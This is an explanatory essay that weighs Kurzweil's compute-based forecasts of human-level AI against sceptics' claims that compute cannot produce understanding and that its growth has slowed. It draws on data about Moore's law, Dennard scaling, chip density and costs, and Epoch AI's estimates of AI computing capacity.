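# Whether growth in computing power can bring machines to understand meaning, and whether that growth has slowed

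## What is being claimed about computing power and understanding?

Computing power, or compute, is the amount of calculation that a machine, a company or the whole world can do. It has grown exponentially for decades, and some forecasters treat that growth as the best guide to when artificial intelligence (AI) will match human intelligence. They estimate how much calculation a human brain performs, project when computing power will pass that estimate, and expect machines with human-level understanding soon afterwards.

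Sceptics give two replies, often together. The first is that more computing power does not help a machine understand meaning, any more than a faster printing press helps a printer follow the book. The second is that the growth has slowed anyway, because chipmakers are running out of room to shrink transistors, the electronic switches that make up a chip. Both replies are hard to assess as people usually state them, because "computing power" can refer to at least six different quantities and "understanding" has at least two meanings.

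### Kurzweil's argument

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil stated the first side most clearly. He introduced his "law of accelerating returns" in a 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and developed it in an essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001). He argued that each stage of a technology supplies the tools for the next, so progress speeds up. As evidence, the essay plots the computing speed that $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation, for 49 calculators and computers of the twentieth century. The doubling time shrank from three years (1910 to 1950) to two (1950 to 1966) and then to about one.

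Kurzweil bases the curve on a small model. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V because engineers use computers to design computers. W then grows at a rate proportional to itself, that is, exponentially. Next he assumes that spending on computers also grows exponentially, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to spending times V. The growth rate itself then rises exponentially, so doubling times keep getting shorter. The assumption about knowledge is the model's weak point, because the equations have no term for ideas becoming harder to find once engineers have used up the easy ones. Kurzweil's grounds for leaving it out are the model's fit to past machines and an analogy with biological evolution.

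Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years at little added cost. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019. He counted the chips it describes as the fifth technology in a series that began with electromechanical calculators, and expected a sixth, probably circuits built in three dimensions, to take over. The end of Moore's law would therefore not refute him unless it brought a lasting halt to growth in computing power per dollar.

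He estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 100 billion nerve cells by 1,000 connections per cell and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. He projected that $1,000 would buy that much computing power around 2023. He noted that even an error of several powers of ten in the brain estimate would move the date by relatively few years, as it would on any steep exponential curve.

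Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that brain-scale hardware is "necessary but not sufficient" for intelligence, and that the software matters more. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) gives separate dates for hardware and software. Kurzweil predicted that supercomputers would have the hardware to emulate human intelligence by 2010, and machines the size of a personal computer by 2020. Effective software models of human intelligence would follow by the mid-2020s. By the end of the 2020s, computers would pass the Turing test, in which a judge converses with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which.

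Kurzweil expected the software to come from reverse engineering the brain. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs his book's argument that the resolution of brain scans doubles every year, databases of brain data double about as fast, and working models follow closely behind the data. It also points out that, although Kurzweil argues that software will develop fast, he never measures its progress in years or compares it with the progress of hardware. His argument therefore doesn't show that the software will arrive on time.

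In 2001 he also outlined another route, training large neural networks (programs loosely modelled on nerve cells) until they could read documents and model their contents. The large language models of the 2020s, which learn by predicting text, came about in roughly that way and owe little to brain scans. This supports his optimism but counts against his main stated reason for it.

Kurzweil has kept to his date of 2029. *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) gives the rules of his bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, who denies that a machine will pass the test by then. In April 2026, Kurzweil told a conference in San Francisco that artificial general intelligence, meaning human-level AI, would arrive by 2029 at the latest, according to the South Korean newspaper report *2032년 이후 노화로 죽지 않는 시대 온다…AI로 수명 되돌려* (이, 2026).

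### Six measures of computing power

Kurzweil measures speed per dollar, but other people who discuss "the growth of computing power" often mean something else. Several of the measures count FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, or FLOP/s, the number of such operations per second.

| Measure | What it counts | What can raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | Switches on one chip | Smaller transistors, larger chips |
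| Clock speed | Steps a processor takes each second | Faster switching, if the chip can shed the heat |
| FLOP/s per chip | Operations one chip does each second | More circuits working in parallel, arithmetic on shorter numbers |
| FLOP/s per dollar (price-performance) | Speed a dollar buys, adjusted for inflation | Better chips, lower prices |
| Total installed capacity | Combined speed of all chips in use | Better chips, more spending |
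| Training compute | Total FLOP spent on making one AI model | Better chips, more of them, longer runs |

Any of these can stall while another grows. Clock speeds levelled off in the early 2000s, when shrinking transistors stopped reducing their heat output proportionally (the end of Dennard scaling), but chips kept getting faster overall because designers put several processors on each one.

AI chips are a more recent example. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, finds that the average performance per dollar spent on them has risen about 49% a year since 2023. It was nearly flat through mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. During the flat period, the total computing power of the chips sold still surged because buyers were spending far more. Whether growth seemed to have stalled in early 2024 therefore depended on which of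 the two was measured.

The growth rate of a single stock of chips can depend on how its capacity is measured. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimates that capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6 times.

Epoch AI converts different chips into H100-equivalents so that it can add them up. One unit is the rated 8-bit speed of an Nvidia H100 chip, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives as 1,979 teraFLOP/s, or about 2 × 10^15 operations per second. Ten such chips match Kurzweil's 2001 figure for a brain. The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI knows of, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has an estimated 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or about 150,000 brains by his reckoning. The comparison is crude, because an 8-bit operation on a chip is not the same as a "calculation"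 in a nerve connection. But unless his estimate is too low by a factor of many thousands, brain-scale hardware can already be bought, and the remaining dispute is about the step from that hardware to intelligence.

### Doubling times, and what "slowed" means

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period of time. If the yearly factor is g, the doubling time in years is ln 2 / ln g, where ln is the natural logarithm. A quantity that multiplies by 2.5 each year therefore doubles every 0.693 / 0.916 ≈ 0.76 years, or about nine months.

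That factor comes from Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, who measured the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter. It has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from a surge in 2023. The result helps to separate three statements that the word "slowed" tends to blur:

- Growth has stopped: the quantity no longer rises.
- Growth is still exponential at a lower rate: the quantity still multiplies every year, by a smaller factor than before.
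- Growth is on trend: the factor has not changed.

The chip sales fit the second statement when measured against 2023, and the third when measured against the period since 2024. They do not support the first at all. Anyone claiming a slowdown therefore has to state the starting date as well as the measure.

Growth in the stock of computing power is also distinct from growth in additions to it, such as chip sales. If quarterly sales stayed constant from now on, the world's stock would still grow, but linearly rather than exponentially. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025 and that 2.7 times as much capacity was installed that year as in 2024.

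Kurzweil's forecast was stronger than any of the three statements, because he expected the growth rate to keep rising. The formula he fitted to his 49 machines, extended to the mid-2020s, gives a doubling time of about eleven months for computing power per dollar. Epoch AI's figure of 49% growth a year gives a doubling time of 21 months. The comparison is rough because the two series cover different machines, but it suggests that growth is still exponential, at about half the pace he needed. That is a serious delay for a forecaster, since a thousandfold gain takes ten years if the quantity doubles yearly and about seventeen at 49% a year.

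### Two senses of understanding

Suppose someone gives a computer system a short story in which Marta orders fish in a restaurant, finds it raw in the middle, sends it back and walks out without paying. When asked whether she ate the fish, the system answers that she probably did not, although the story never mentions eating.

In one sense, the system understands the story if it can keep this up, for example by also explaining why the waiter might be annoyed and by changing its answer sensibly if it turns out that the restaurant is a sushi bar or that Marta paid in advance. This is understanding as competence, the correct and flexible use of words and concepts across situations, including new ones. It comes in degrees, and an outsider can test it.

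Understanding as content, by contrast, depends on whether anything in the system is *about* fish and waiters, as a diner's thoughts are, or whether the system only rearranges marks that mean something to its users. The philosopher John Searle argued that running a program can never be enough for this kind of understanding. Someone who agrees with him can watch the system answer every question about Marta perfectly and still not be convinced that it understands.

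Kurzweil's date is a forecast about competence, because the Turing test measures behaviour. In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), he conceded that no objective test can settle whether machines are conscious, but predicted that people would in practice accept their claims to be.

The sceptics' first reply comes in two versions. The first is about content and is a claim of principle, so no benchmark can test it directly. The second is that competence itself is a conceptual problem, which people solve by finding the right idea or representation, not by doing more of a known calculation. Astronomers who described the planets' paths with circles upon circles could have hired more clerks and added more circles, but Kepler's ellipse was a different kind of advance. Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, pressed an objection of this type against Kurzweil, and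 the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes of a "barrier of meaning" that AI has yet to cross. However, a known calculation might itself produce new representations. Experiments can test whether training a neural network does this. If it does, computing power helps with conceptual problems after all.

### Why the two replies are independent

Neither reply entails the other. Computing power could grow forever without producing understanding, or it could be capable of producing understanding but stop growing before there is enough of it. That leaves four possible situations, with different consequences for predicting when human-level AI will arrive.

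| | Growth has slowed | Growth has not slowed |
|---|---|---|
| **More computing power does not bring understanding** | Dates read off the curve have no basis, and a recovery in growth would not restore one | Machines keep getting more powerful without understanding more; the date depends on new ideas, which no hardware curve predicts |
| **More computing power does bring understanding** | Human-level AI comes later than the old curve implied; how much later depends on the new rate | The extrapolation stands, provided the forecaster knows how much computing power is enough |

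Kurzweil distinguished the question of whether computing power will keep growing from the question of whether machines can understand. His 2005 book answers the objections "Exponential Trends Don't Last Forever" and "The Criticism from Software" under separate headings, and discusses whether a computer can be conscious under a third. Some of his critics and admirers have been less careful, treating a year of slow progress in chips as evidence against machine understanding, or a larger data centre as evidence for it.

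A sceptic may hold both that computing power cannot bring machines to understand meaning and that its growth has slowed. But the second claim matters only to people who think computing power helps at least somewhat, because if it does not help, the speed of its growth is irrelevant. Even for them, the force of the claim depends on the kind of slowdown. If growth had stopped altogether, further gains would have to come from algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same result with less computing power.

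The hardest case to forecast is between the table's two rows, where more computing power helps but with diminishing returns. Suppose each equal gain in competence requires a tenfold increase in training compute. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the most advanced language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about 17 months. If growth slowed to 2.5 times a year, it would take about 30 months. That slowdown would nearly double the wait for each gain, but it wouldn't rule any of them out.

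## Has progress in the chips themselves slowed?

People who think that growth in computing power has ended usually cite Moore's law, which covers only the number of transistors on a chip. For about thirty years, each generation of chips had more transistors than the last, and the transistors also switched faster, cost less and gave off no more heat per square millimetre. Those gains have since slowed, at different times and by very different amounts.

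### Moore's observation and its first slowdown

In 1965, three years before he co-founded Intel, Gordon Moore was head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor and published an article about the cost of chips. Adding components to a chip at first lowers the cost of each one, because the chip costs about the same to make and package however many it has, but too many raise the risk that a single defect will ruin it. The cost per component is lowest at some number in between, which Moore put at about 10 in 1962 and 50 in 1965, according to Tuomi's *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*. He also observed that the number of components on such chips had roughly doubled every year since the first one in 1959. Ten more years at that pace would give 65,000 components by 1975.

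In 1975 Moore divided the past growth among its causes. Chips had become about 20 times larger and components about 32 times denser, which together make a factor of 640. He attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", such as layouts that wasted less space. He thought engineers had little left to gain from such cleverness, so he lowered his forecast to a doubling every two years. He also switched from counting the components on the cheapest kind of chip to counting those on the most complex one.

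The familiar version of Moore's law already includes a slowdown, from a doubling time of one year to two. The familiar 18-month figure did not come from Moore. He attributed it to a colleague at Intel who had combined the two-year rule with rising clock speeds.

### Why shrinking used to bring speed without heat

In 1974 Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, worked out why smaller transistors could also be faster ones. The argument needs one formula, which the computer architect John Hennessy (2020) puts at the head of his account of how processors have changed:

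P = C × V² × f

P is the power a switching transistor turns into heat, C is its capacitance (the charge it must take on per volt to switch), V is the supply voltage, and f is the number of times it switches per second.

Suppose engineers shrink every length on the chip by a factor of k. The capacitance C falls by the same factor. If they also lower the voltage V by a factor of k, the electric field inside the transistor stays the same, and because the electrons have less far to travel, the frequency f can rise by a factor of k. The heat per transistor goes from P = C × V² × f to (C/k) × (V/k)² × (k × f), which is P/k². Each transistor also takes up 1/k² of its old area, so the heat per square millimetre stays the same. A typical generation had a k of about 1.4, which gave twice as many transistors, running 40% faster, on a chip that was no harder to cool.

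The result depends on the voltage, which enters the formula squared:

| | Voltage falls by k, frequency rises by k | Voltage stays, frequency rises by k | Voltage and frequency both stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat per transistor | P/k² | P | P/k |
| Transistors per mm² | k² times as many | k² times as many | k² times as many |
| Heat per mm² | Unchanged | k² times as much | k times as much |

If the voltage stays fixed while the clock speed keeps rising, the heat per square millimetre doubles with each generation of chips and reaches 32 times its starting value after five. If the clock speed also stays fixed, the heat still rises, but more slowly.

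### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor that is switched off should pass no current, but a little leaks through. The amount depends on the threshold voltage, the level at which the transistor turns on. Fast switching requires a supply voltage well above the threshold, so designers can't keep lowering the supply without lowering the threshold too. But leakage rises exponentially as the threshold falls. In an ideal transistor at room temperature, it grows tenfold with each reduction of 60 millivolts. That figure follows from the thermal energy of electrons, and no improvement in manufacturing can get a conventional transistor below it.

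For decades the leakage current was so small that designers could ignore it. By about 2005 it produced a substantial part of a chip's heat, and a warmer chip leaks more, which warms it further. Supply voltages had by then fallen from five volts to a little over one, and they have fallen only slightly since.

Clock speeds levelled off at the same time. Intel's first microprocessor ran at 740 kilohertz in 1971, and its Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, about 5,000 times faster. The fastest desktop processors of 2024 briefly reached around 6 gigahertz. If clock speeds had kept rising by 40% every two years after 2004, they would have passed 100 gigahertz by 2024.

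The formula also predicts how energy efficiency should have changed. The energy for one switching operation is proportional to C × V², which falls by a factor of k³, or about 2.8, per generation under Dennard's rules. If the voltage stays fixed, it falls only by a factor of k, or about 1.4. A keynote speaker quoted by insideHPC put the actual gains in performance per watt at 2.8 times per generation while voltages were falling and about 1.3 times afterwards, very near the prediction.

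### What happened to processor speed, efficiency and price

The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) concluded that power consumption had become the limit on the performance of single processors. Chipmakers had already responded by putting several lower-power processors, or cores, on each chip, but this helps only with work that programmers can divide up. Under Amdahl's law, if 1% of a program has to run step by step, 64 cores run it less than 40 times as fast as one core, and no number of cores can run it more than 100 times as fast. This limit greatly affects ordinary software but has much less effect on the arithmetic of neural networks, most of which can run in parallel.

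Single-processor performance grew by 52% a year from 1986 to 2003, according to a chart Hennessy uses from his work with David Patterson. The chart shows each year's best score on SPECint, a standard set of programs that work mainly with whole numbers. Growth then slowed to 23% a year until 2011, 12% until 2015, and about 3% in the last few years of the series, which ends in 2018. Speed doubles in 20 months at 52% a year, but takes 23 years to double at 3%.

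Gains in energy efficiency slowed much less. The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey and his colleagues measured how many computations a machine could perform per unit of electricity at full load, using computers from the 1940s onwards. The number doubled every 1.57 years, a pattern now known as Koomey's law. After 2000 the doubling time lengthened to 2.6 years, which reduces the gain over ten years from about 80 times to about 14 times.

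Growth in price-performance, the measure Kurzweil relied on, also slowed. AI Impacts reported in 2017 that computing power per dollar had grown about tenfold every four years over the previous 25 years, but that over the most recent six to eight years the rate had slowed to tenfold every 10 to 16 years. These figures are for general computing hardware and predate the surge in demand for AI chips, whose price-performance has since grown considerably faster.

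### Transistor density in the 3 nm and 2 nm generations

Moore's law continued after Dennard scaling ended. Engineers kept making transistors smaller, even though the smaller ones no longer ran much faster. It is easiest to judge whether transistors are still shrinking at the old pace by looking at Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes most of the world's advanced chips. TSMC names its chip generations after lengths, such as 7, 3 and 2 nanometres (nm), but these names no longer match the size of anything on the chip.

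TSMC states that its 7 nm process packed logic, the circuits that calculate, three times as densely as its 16 nm process. The main version of its 2 nm process packs logic only 1.2 times as densely as its 3 nm process, and the gain for a whole chip is 1.15 times. AnandTech's *TSMC Unveils N2 Process Node* explains that such whole-chip figures assume a chip that is 50% logic, 30% memory and 20% analogue circuits. The same article gives a gain of about 1.3 times for the step from 5 nm to 3 nm.

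Tom's Hardware reports that volume production at 2 nm began in the last quarter of 2025, roughly two years after the version of 3 nm that TSMC uses for comparison. Under Moore's law, density would have doubled in that time. At a gain of 15% every two years, doubling takes about ten years. TSMC's planned processes would not restore the old pace either. A16, due in 2026, should raise chip density by up to 10% over 2 nm, and A14, due in 2028, should raise logic density by somewhat more than 20%. TSMC is advertising its own products, so it is unlikely to have understated these gains.

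Whole chips shrink less than logic does, mainly because of their memory cells. Processors keep the data they need most in static random-access memory (SRAM), which normally uses six transistors to hold one bit. The transistors in a cell have to be closely matched, but very small transistors vary too much from one to the next. Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* reports that these cells stopped shrinking in the 3 nm generation and began shrinking again at 2 nm.

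Growth in memory density resumed from a low base. The analyst Scotten Jones (2025), in *IEDM 2025*, gives 25 megabits per square millimetre for TSMC's memory at 7 nm, which entered production in 2018. TSMC reports about 38 for 2 nm. Density therefore rose by roughly half in seven years, and at that rate it would take nearly twelve years to double.

The number of transistors on the largest chips has nevertheless kept growing at close to the historical rate. Intel's Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000, and Nvidia's GB202 graphics processor had 92 billion in 2025, a doubling every 27 months. Part of that growth came from making chips larger, since the Nvidia chip has about three and a half times the area. Moore also counted larger chips among the causes of growth, but chips can't get much larger. The machines that print circuits can expose only about 850 square millimetres at a time, and GB202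 already covers some 750. Designers who want more transistors than fit on one chip now join several chips in one package, which doesn't make the transistors smaller or cheaper.

### Cost per transistor and the price of factories

Moore's 1965 article was mainly about making transistors cheaper. He expected the manufacturing cost per component to fall to a tenth of its 1965 level within five years. For the most advanced chips, that cost is no longer falling at anything like that rate.

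Jones works for TechInsights, a firm that sells cost models of chip production. He examined a widespread rumour that TSMC would charge $30,000 for a 2 nm wafer, the silicon disc from which it cuts chips. He estimates that 3 nm wafers cost less than $20,000, so the price would rise by more than 50% while transistor density rose by 15%, making each transistor at least 30% more expensive. Jones doubts the rumour and expects most customers to pay less. But even if 3 nm wafers cost $20,000, the 2 nm price would have to stay below $23,000 for transistors to become cheaper, assuming the same share of chips work. Smaller transistors are therefore no longer automatically cheaper, though new processes still reduce power consumption, and many customers will pay for that alone.

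One cause is the rising cost of chip factories. Rock's law, named after the investor Arthur Rock, holds that the cost of building one doubles about every four years. This cost was already affecting the industry in the mid-1980s, when Intel had a leading design for a one-megabit memory chip but would have had to spend $400 million on new facilities to sell it in quantity. Tuomi recounts that Intel left that market instead.

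TSMC announced in 2024 that its first three factories in Arizona would cost more than $65 billion, or about $22 billion each. Compared with Intel's $400 million, that is a doubling roughly every seven years, not adjusted for inflation. The comparison is rough because the two projects differ in kind, but it suggests that Rock's law has overstated the rise. A manufacturer can bear such costs if it sells enough chips, but fewer companies can now do so. Jones compares only TSMC, Samsung and Intel in the 2 nm class.

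### How much research each doubling takes

The steady growth of transistor numbers has also taken more and more work. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates how many researchers it takes to keep Moore's law going. It defines research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. If ideas were no harder to find than before, a constant number of researchers would produce a constant rate of exponential growth.

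They used a growth rate of 35% a year throughout, which with continuous compounding is a doubling every two years. To estimate the number of researchers, they divided companies' total spending on semiconductor research by the wage of a highly skilled worker. The OECD points out that this is not a headcount, because companies also spend research money on equipment and materials. By this measure, each doubling now takes more than 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. Research productivity therefore fell by 6.8% a year, according to the summary in the American Economic Association's *A dearth of ideas* (2020), a rate that halves it about every ten years.

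Two of the assumptions could distort the figure, in opposite directions. Chip companies also do research to save power or add functions, so some of the effort may not have gone into density, and productivity may have fallen less than the estimate implies. But if density has been growing more slowly than 35% a year, productivity has fallen further.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on an earlier version of the study, objects to the word "harder". It argues that after 25 doublings a chip is about 32 million times as dense as at the start, and the next doubling adds as much density as all the earlier ones combined, so there is no reason to expect the same number of people to achieve it. This is a fair point about what counts as a normal rate of progress, but it does not refute the measurement. Anyone forecasting the growth of computing power still needs to know how much effort the next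 doubling will take.

The measurement is a particular problem for Kurzweil because the second version of his model makes the growth rate proportional to spending. Research effort on chips rose 18-fold, but the growth rate of transistor density did not rise. This is not an exact test, since Kurzweil meant spending on computers in general. But it is strong evidence that he was wrong to leave out diminishing returns, and that rising budgets kept the trend steady rather than speeding it up as he expected.

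### Was the trend ever regular?

The Finnish researcher Ilkka Tuomi argues that Moore's law can't end because it "never was valid". Using Intel's list of its microprocessors, he found that the transistor count doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, about every 33 months after the 80386 chip of the 1980s, and about every 54 months from the Pentium to the Pentium II. Over ten years, the first rate would multiply the number of transistors by about 44, and the last by less than five.

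He adds that the meaning of transistor counts changed over time. In 1998 Intel sold a Celeron processor with 7.5 million transistors and, a couple of months later, a version with 19 million. The extra transistors were memory that Intel had moved onto the chip. Dates can also vary. One memory chip can be dated to 1976, when it became available, or to 1983, when its sales peaked, so anyone drawing a graph can choose the date that makes the line straighter.

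Mollick (2006) similarly finds the admiration for Moore's law "curiously out of place" given its record, and notes that the law is reputed to be a self-fulfilling prophecy because companies use it to set their production targets.

Kurzweil replied to Tuomi in 2003, arguing that computing had grown exponentially by many measures, even if the doubling times differed. Tuomi's own data give Kurzweil some support. Transistor counts rose from 2,250 in 1971 to 42 million in 2000, an average doubling time of 24.5 months, which is close to Moore's revised forecast. The two were also defending different claims. Kurzweil's curve shows speed per dollar, so it would hold even if transistor counts grew slowly for a decade. But Tuomi's objection to how people choose data points applies to any graph of selected machines, including Kurzweil's graph of 49. The growth over three decades was real, but its pace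 within any one decade was too uneven to support predicting a precise date.

### Is Moore's law dead?

Executives have given opposite answers, and each had a commercial interest in the answer they gave. In September 2022 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, declared Moore's law dead. He was defending the high prices of new graphics cards, and Nvidia's business depends on customers believing that specialised designs now matter more than smaller transistors. A few days later Pat Gelsinger, then head of Intel, said the law was alive. Intel makes its own chips and was asking investors and governments to help pay for new factories. TSMC and Samsung, which make money by selling each new process, had both claimed in 2019 to be keeping pace with the law.

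Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. In 2015 Brian Krzanich, then head of Intel, conceded that the company's doubling time was closer to two and a half years than two. At the end of 2023 Gelsinger himself said it was closer to three and that there had definitely been a slowdown. Hennessy shows Intel's processors falling about tenfold behind Moore's forecast. He spoke as an academic, but he also chairs Google's parent company, which designs specialised chips.

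Much of the remaining disagreement is about what to count. If Moore's law means the number of transistors that a company can put into one package, progress is slightly behind schedule. If it means transistors per square millimetre, the latest doubling time is around five times as long as Moore's, according to TSMC's figures. If it means a steady fall in the cost of each component, as Moore wrote in 1965, it may already have stopped for the most advanced chips.

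| Measure | Earlier doubling time | Later doubling time | Slower since about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of a single processor | 1.7 years | 3.3 years, later more than 20 | 2003 |
| Computations per unit of energy | 1.6 years | 2.6 years | 2000 |
| Computing power per dollar, general hardware | 1.2 years | 3 to 5 years | 2010 |
| Transistors on the largest chips | 2 years | 2.3 years | No clear break |
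| Transistor density, whole chip | 2 years | About 10 years | 2020 |

The last row rests on a single step, from 3 nm to 2 nm, and the rows cover different periods and machines. Even so, the sceptics' claim of a slowdown holds for nearly every measure of the chips themselves. Only the speed of a single processor on ordinary programs has nearly stopped improving, and that measure matters least to neural networks. The row on price is the one that counts against Kurzweil's dates, because he needed the doubling time to shrink to less than a year by the 2020s, and on general hardware it had lengthened to at least three years.

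## Has the computing power available to AI stopped growing exponentially?

Single processors have nearly stopped getting faster, but the computing power available to AI has kept multiplying. Chip designers used extra transistors to do more arithmetic in parallel, engineers used fewer bits to represent each number, and companies bought far more chips. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter still doubles about every nine months. Other measures have grown faster or more slowly, but there is no good evidence that any of them has stopped growing. The recent trend in the computing power used to train individual models is uncertain because companies now publish so little about it.

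### Parallel arithmetic and matrix units

Most of the computation in a neural network is matrix multiplication. Each layer holds a grid of numbers called weights. To compute one output, the chip multiplies a row of weights by the incoming numbers and adds up the products. A layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs needs 100 million multiplications for every word it handles. None of the outputs depends on the others, so thousands of circuits can work on them at once, each at a modest clock speed.

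Graphics processors suited this work because they already had thousands of small arithmetic units for calculating the colours of pixels. In 2017 Nvidia added tensor cores, which only multiply matrices. They save energy by doing much more arithmetic for each number the chip fetches and each instruction it reads. Moving a number around a chip can take more energy than multiplying it, and reading instructions takes energy too. The first tensor cores multiplied two four-by-four matrices in one step, which takes 64 multiplications and uses each number four times.

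For *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues gathered data on about 500 AI supercomputers that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. They use several features to decide whether a chip counts as an AI chip, including whether it has dedicated matrix units.

### How much of the gain comes from shorter numbers

A computer can store a decimal number in 32, 16, 8 or even 4 bits, but fewer bits hold fewer digits. Scientists who simulate the weather often need 64 bits, but neural networks tolerate rounding well because each output is a sum of thousands of products, and the small errors largely cancel out. Shorter numbers can be multiplied by smaller circuits, and the same connection to memory can carry more numbers at once. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives the rule of thumb that halving the length of the numbers roughly doubles a chip's operations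 per second.

Differences in number format can inflate comparisons between old and new machines. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's Summit, the leading AI supercomputer in 2019, had 27,648 Nvidia V100 chips. Colossus, the leader in March 2025, had 200,000 chips of the H100 generation, about seven times as many. Pilz and colleagues put its computing power at more than 50 times Summit's when both use 16-bit numbers, so each newer chip was seven or eight times as fast. But an H100 can also multiply matrices of 8-bit numbers, which the V100's tensor cores can't, and it does so at twice its 16-bit speed. Comparing each chip at its fastest therefore gives a gain of about 15 times, with a factor of two coming from the number format and the rest from better chips.

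Between 2019 and 2025, AI training moved from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit ones and partly on to 8-bit ones. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles the operations per second, so two halvings multiply them by four, or by about 1.26 a year over six years. Pilz and colleagues found that the computing power of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5 times a year. They measured every machine at 16 bits, so none of that growth comes from the change of format. Measuring each machine in the format used at the time could have given a growth rate of a little over three times a year.

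Shorter numbers help anyone training a model, as long as the model still works about as well. But engineers can't keep shortening them for long. Common formats already use only 8 or 4 bits, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to shrink them further. Epoch AI also found that new formats took three to four years to become widely used. At that pace, the step from 8 bits to 4 would add around 20% a year while it lasted.

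When the number format stays fixed, AI chips in general have improved by 28% a year at 32 bits and 38% at 16 bits, according to figures that Pilz and colleagues cite. The chips in the leading supercomputers improved faster, by about 60% a year at 16 bits, probably because supercomputer owners mainly buy the best chips available.

### New capacity since 2022

The broadest measure is the computing power of all the AI chips sold in a quarter, which Epoch AI expresses in H100-equivalents. Chip companies rarely disclose how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates the numbers from revenue, prices, company statements and analysts' reports. Most of its uncertainty ranges span a factor of about 1.5 in either direction from the central estimate. The figures include delivered chips that are not yet running, and they are based on the chips' rated speed, which is seldom reached in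 practice.

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that new capacity has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, compared with roughly 6 in 2023. The 2023 surge came as companies rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI also sees some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but it is not statistically significant, so ordinary variation between quarters could have produced it. It might also be a lull between two generations of chips. Nvidia had only just begun to ship its new Rubin chips, and had recorded no sales of them by the end of its July quarter.

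Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped the equivalent of about 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much computing power as in the second. The number of chips rose by about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from a more powerful chip. A single quarter at one supplier doesn't establish a trend, but these shipments equal about a tenth of all the AI computing power that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025.

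In January 2026, Epoch AI had estimated faster growth from the same kind of sales data, at 3.3 times a year since 2022 (90% confidence interval 2.7 to 4.1). Most of the difference comes from the starting date, because the January estimate includes the surge of 2023 and the October one doesn't. The chips in the January table add up to about 91,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2022 and about 534,000 a year later, a 5.9-fold increase. One year of growth at 6 times and two years at 2.5 times multiply capacity by 37.5, an average of about 3.3 times a year. Epoch AI fitted a curve instead of taking such an average, but the arithmetic shows that both estimates can be right.

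Growth of 2.5 times a year since 2024 is slower than in 2023, but no slower than the longer-run average. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown about 2.3 times a year since 2019. That estimate already includes the surge, because chips of the H100 generation made up 77% of the total.

### The other measures

The growth rates below all come from Epoch AI, except the one for supercomputers.

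| Measure | Growth per year (doubling time) | Period | What it covers | Has growth stopped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New capacity | 2.5 times (9 months) | 2024 to 2026 | Peak 8-bit speed of AI chips sold each quarter | No, but slower than in 2023 |
| Price-performance | 1.49 times (21 months) | 2023 to 2025 | Speed per 2025 dollar, adjusted for number length | No, but it grows in spurts |
| Largest data centre | 3.3 times (7 months) | August 2024 to mid-2026 | Peak 8-bit speed of a single site | No, but a pause until late 2027 is likely |
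| Leading AI supercomputers, Pilz and colleagues | 2.5 times (9 months) | 2019 to early 2025 | Peak 16-bit speed of machines in the top ten | Not by early 2025 |
| Training compute per model | 5 times (5 months) | Since 2020 | Total FLOP for the most advanced language models | Unclear since 2025 |
| Agentic inference capacity | 4.6 times (5 months) | One year, to 2026 | Capacity to run AI agents | No |
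| 8-bit capacity | 2.6 times (9 months) | The same year | Peak 8-bit speed | No |
| Anthropic's compute spending | 4 times (6 months) | 2023 to late 2026 | Dollars | No |
| OpenAI's compute spending | 3 times (8 months) | Up to 2026 | Dollars | No |

### Better chips or more money?

The computing power that companies buy equals the money they spend multiplied by the computing power each dollar buys (price-performance), so the growth factors multiply too. New capacity grows by a factor of 2.5 a year and price-performance by 1.49, which implies that spending grows by a factor of about 1.7 (2.5 / 1.49 ≈ 1.7). Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66% for yearly growth in price-performance, which would put the growth factor for spending between 1.5 and 1.8.

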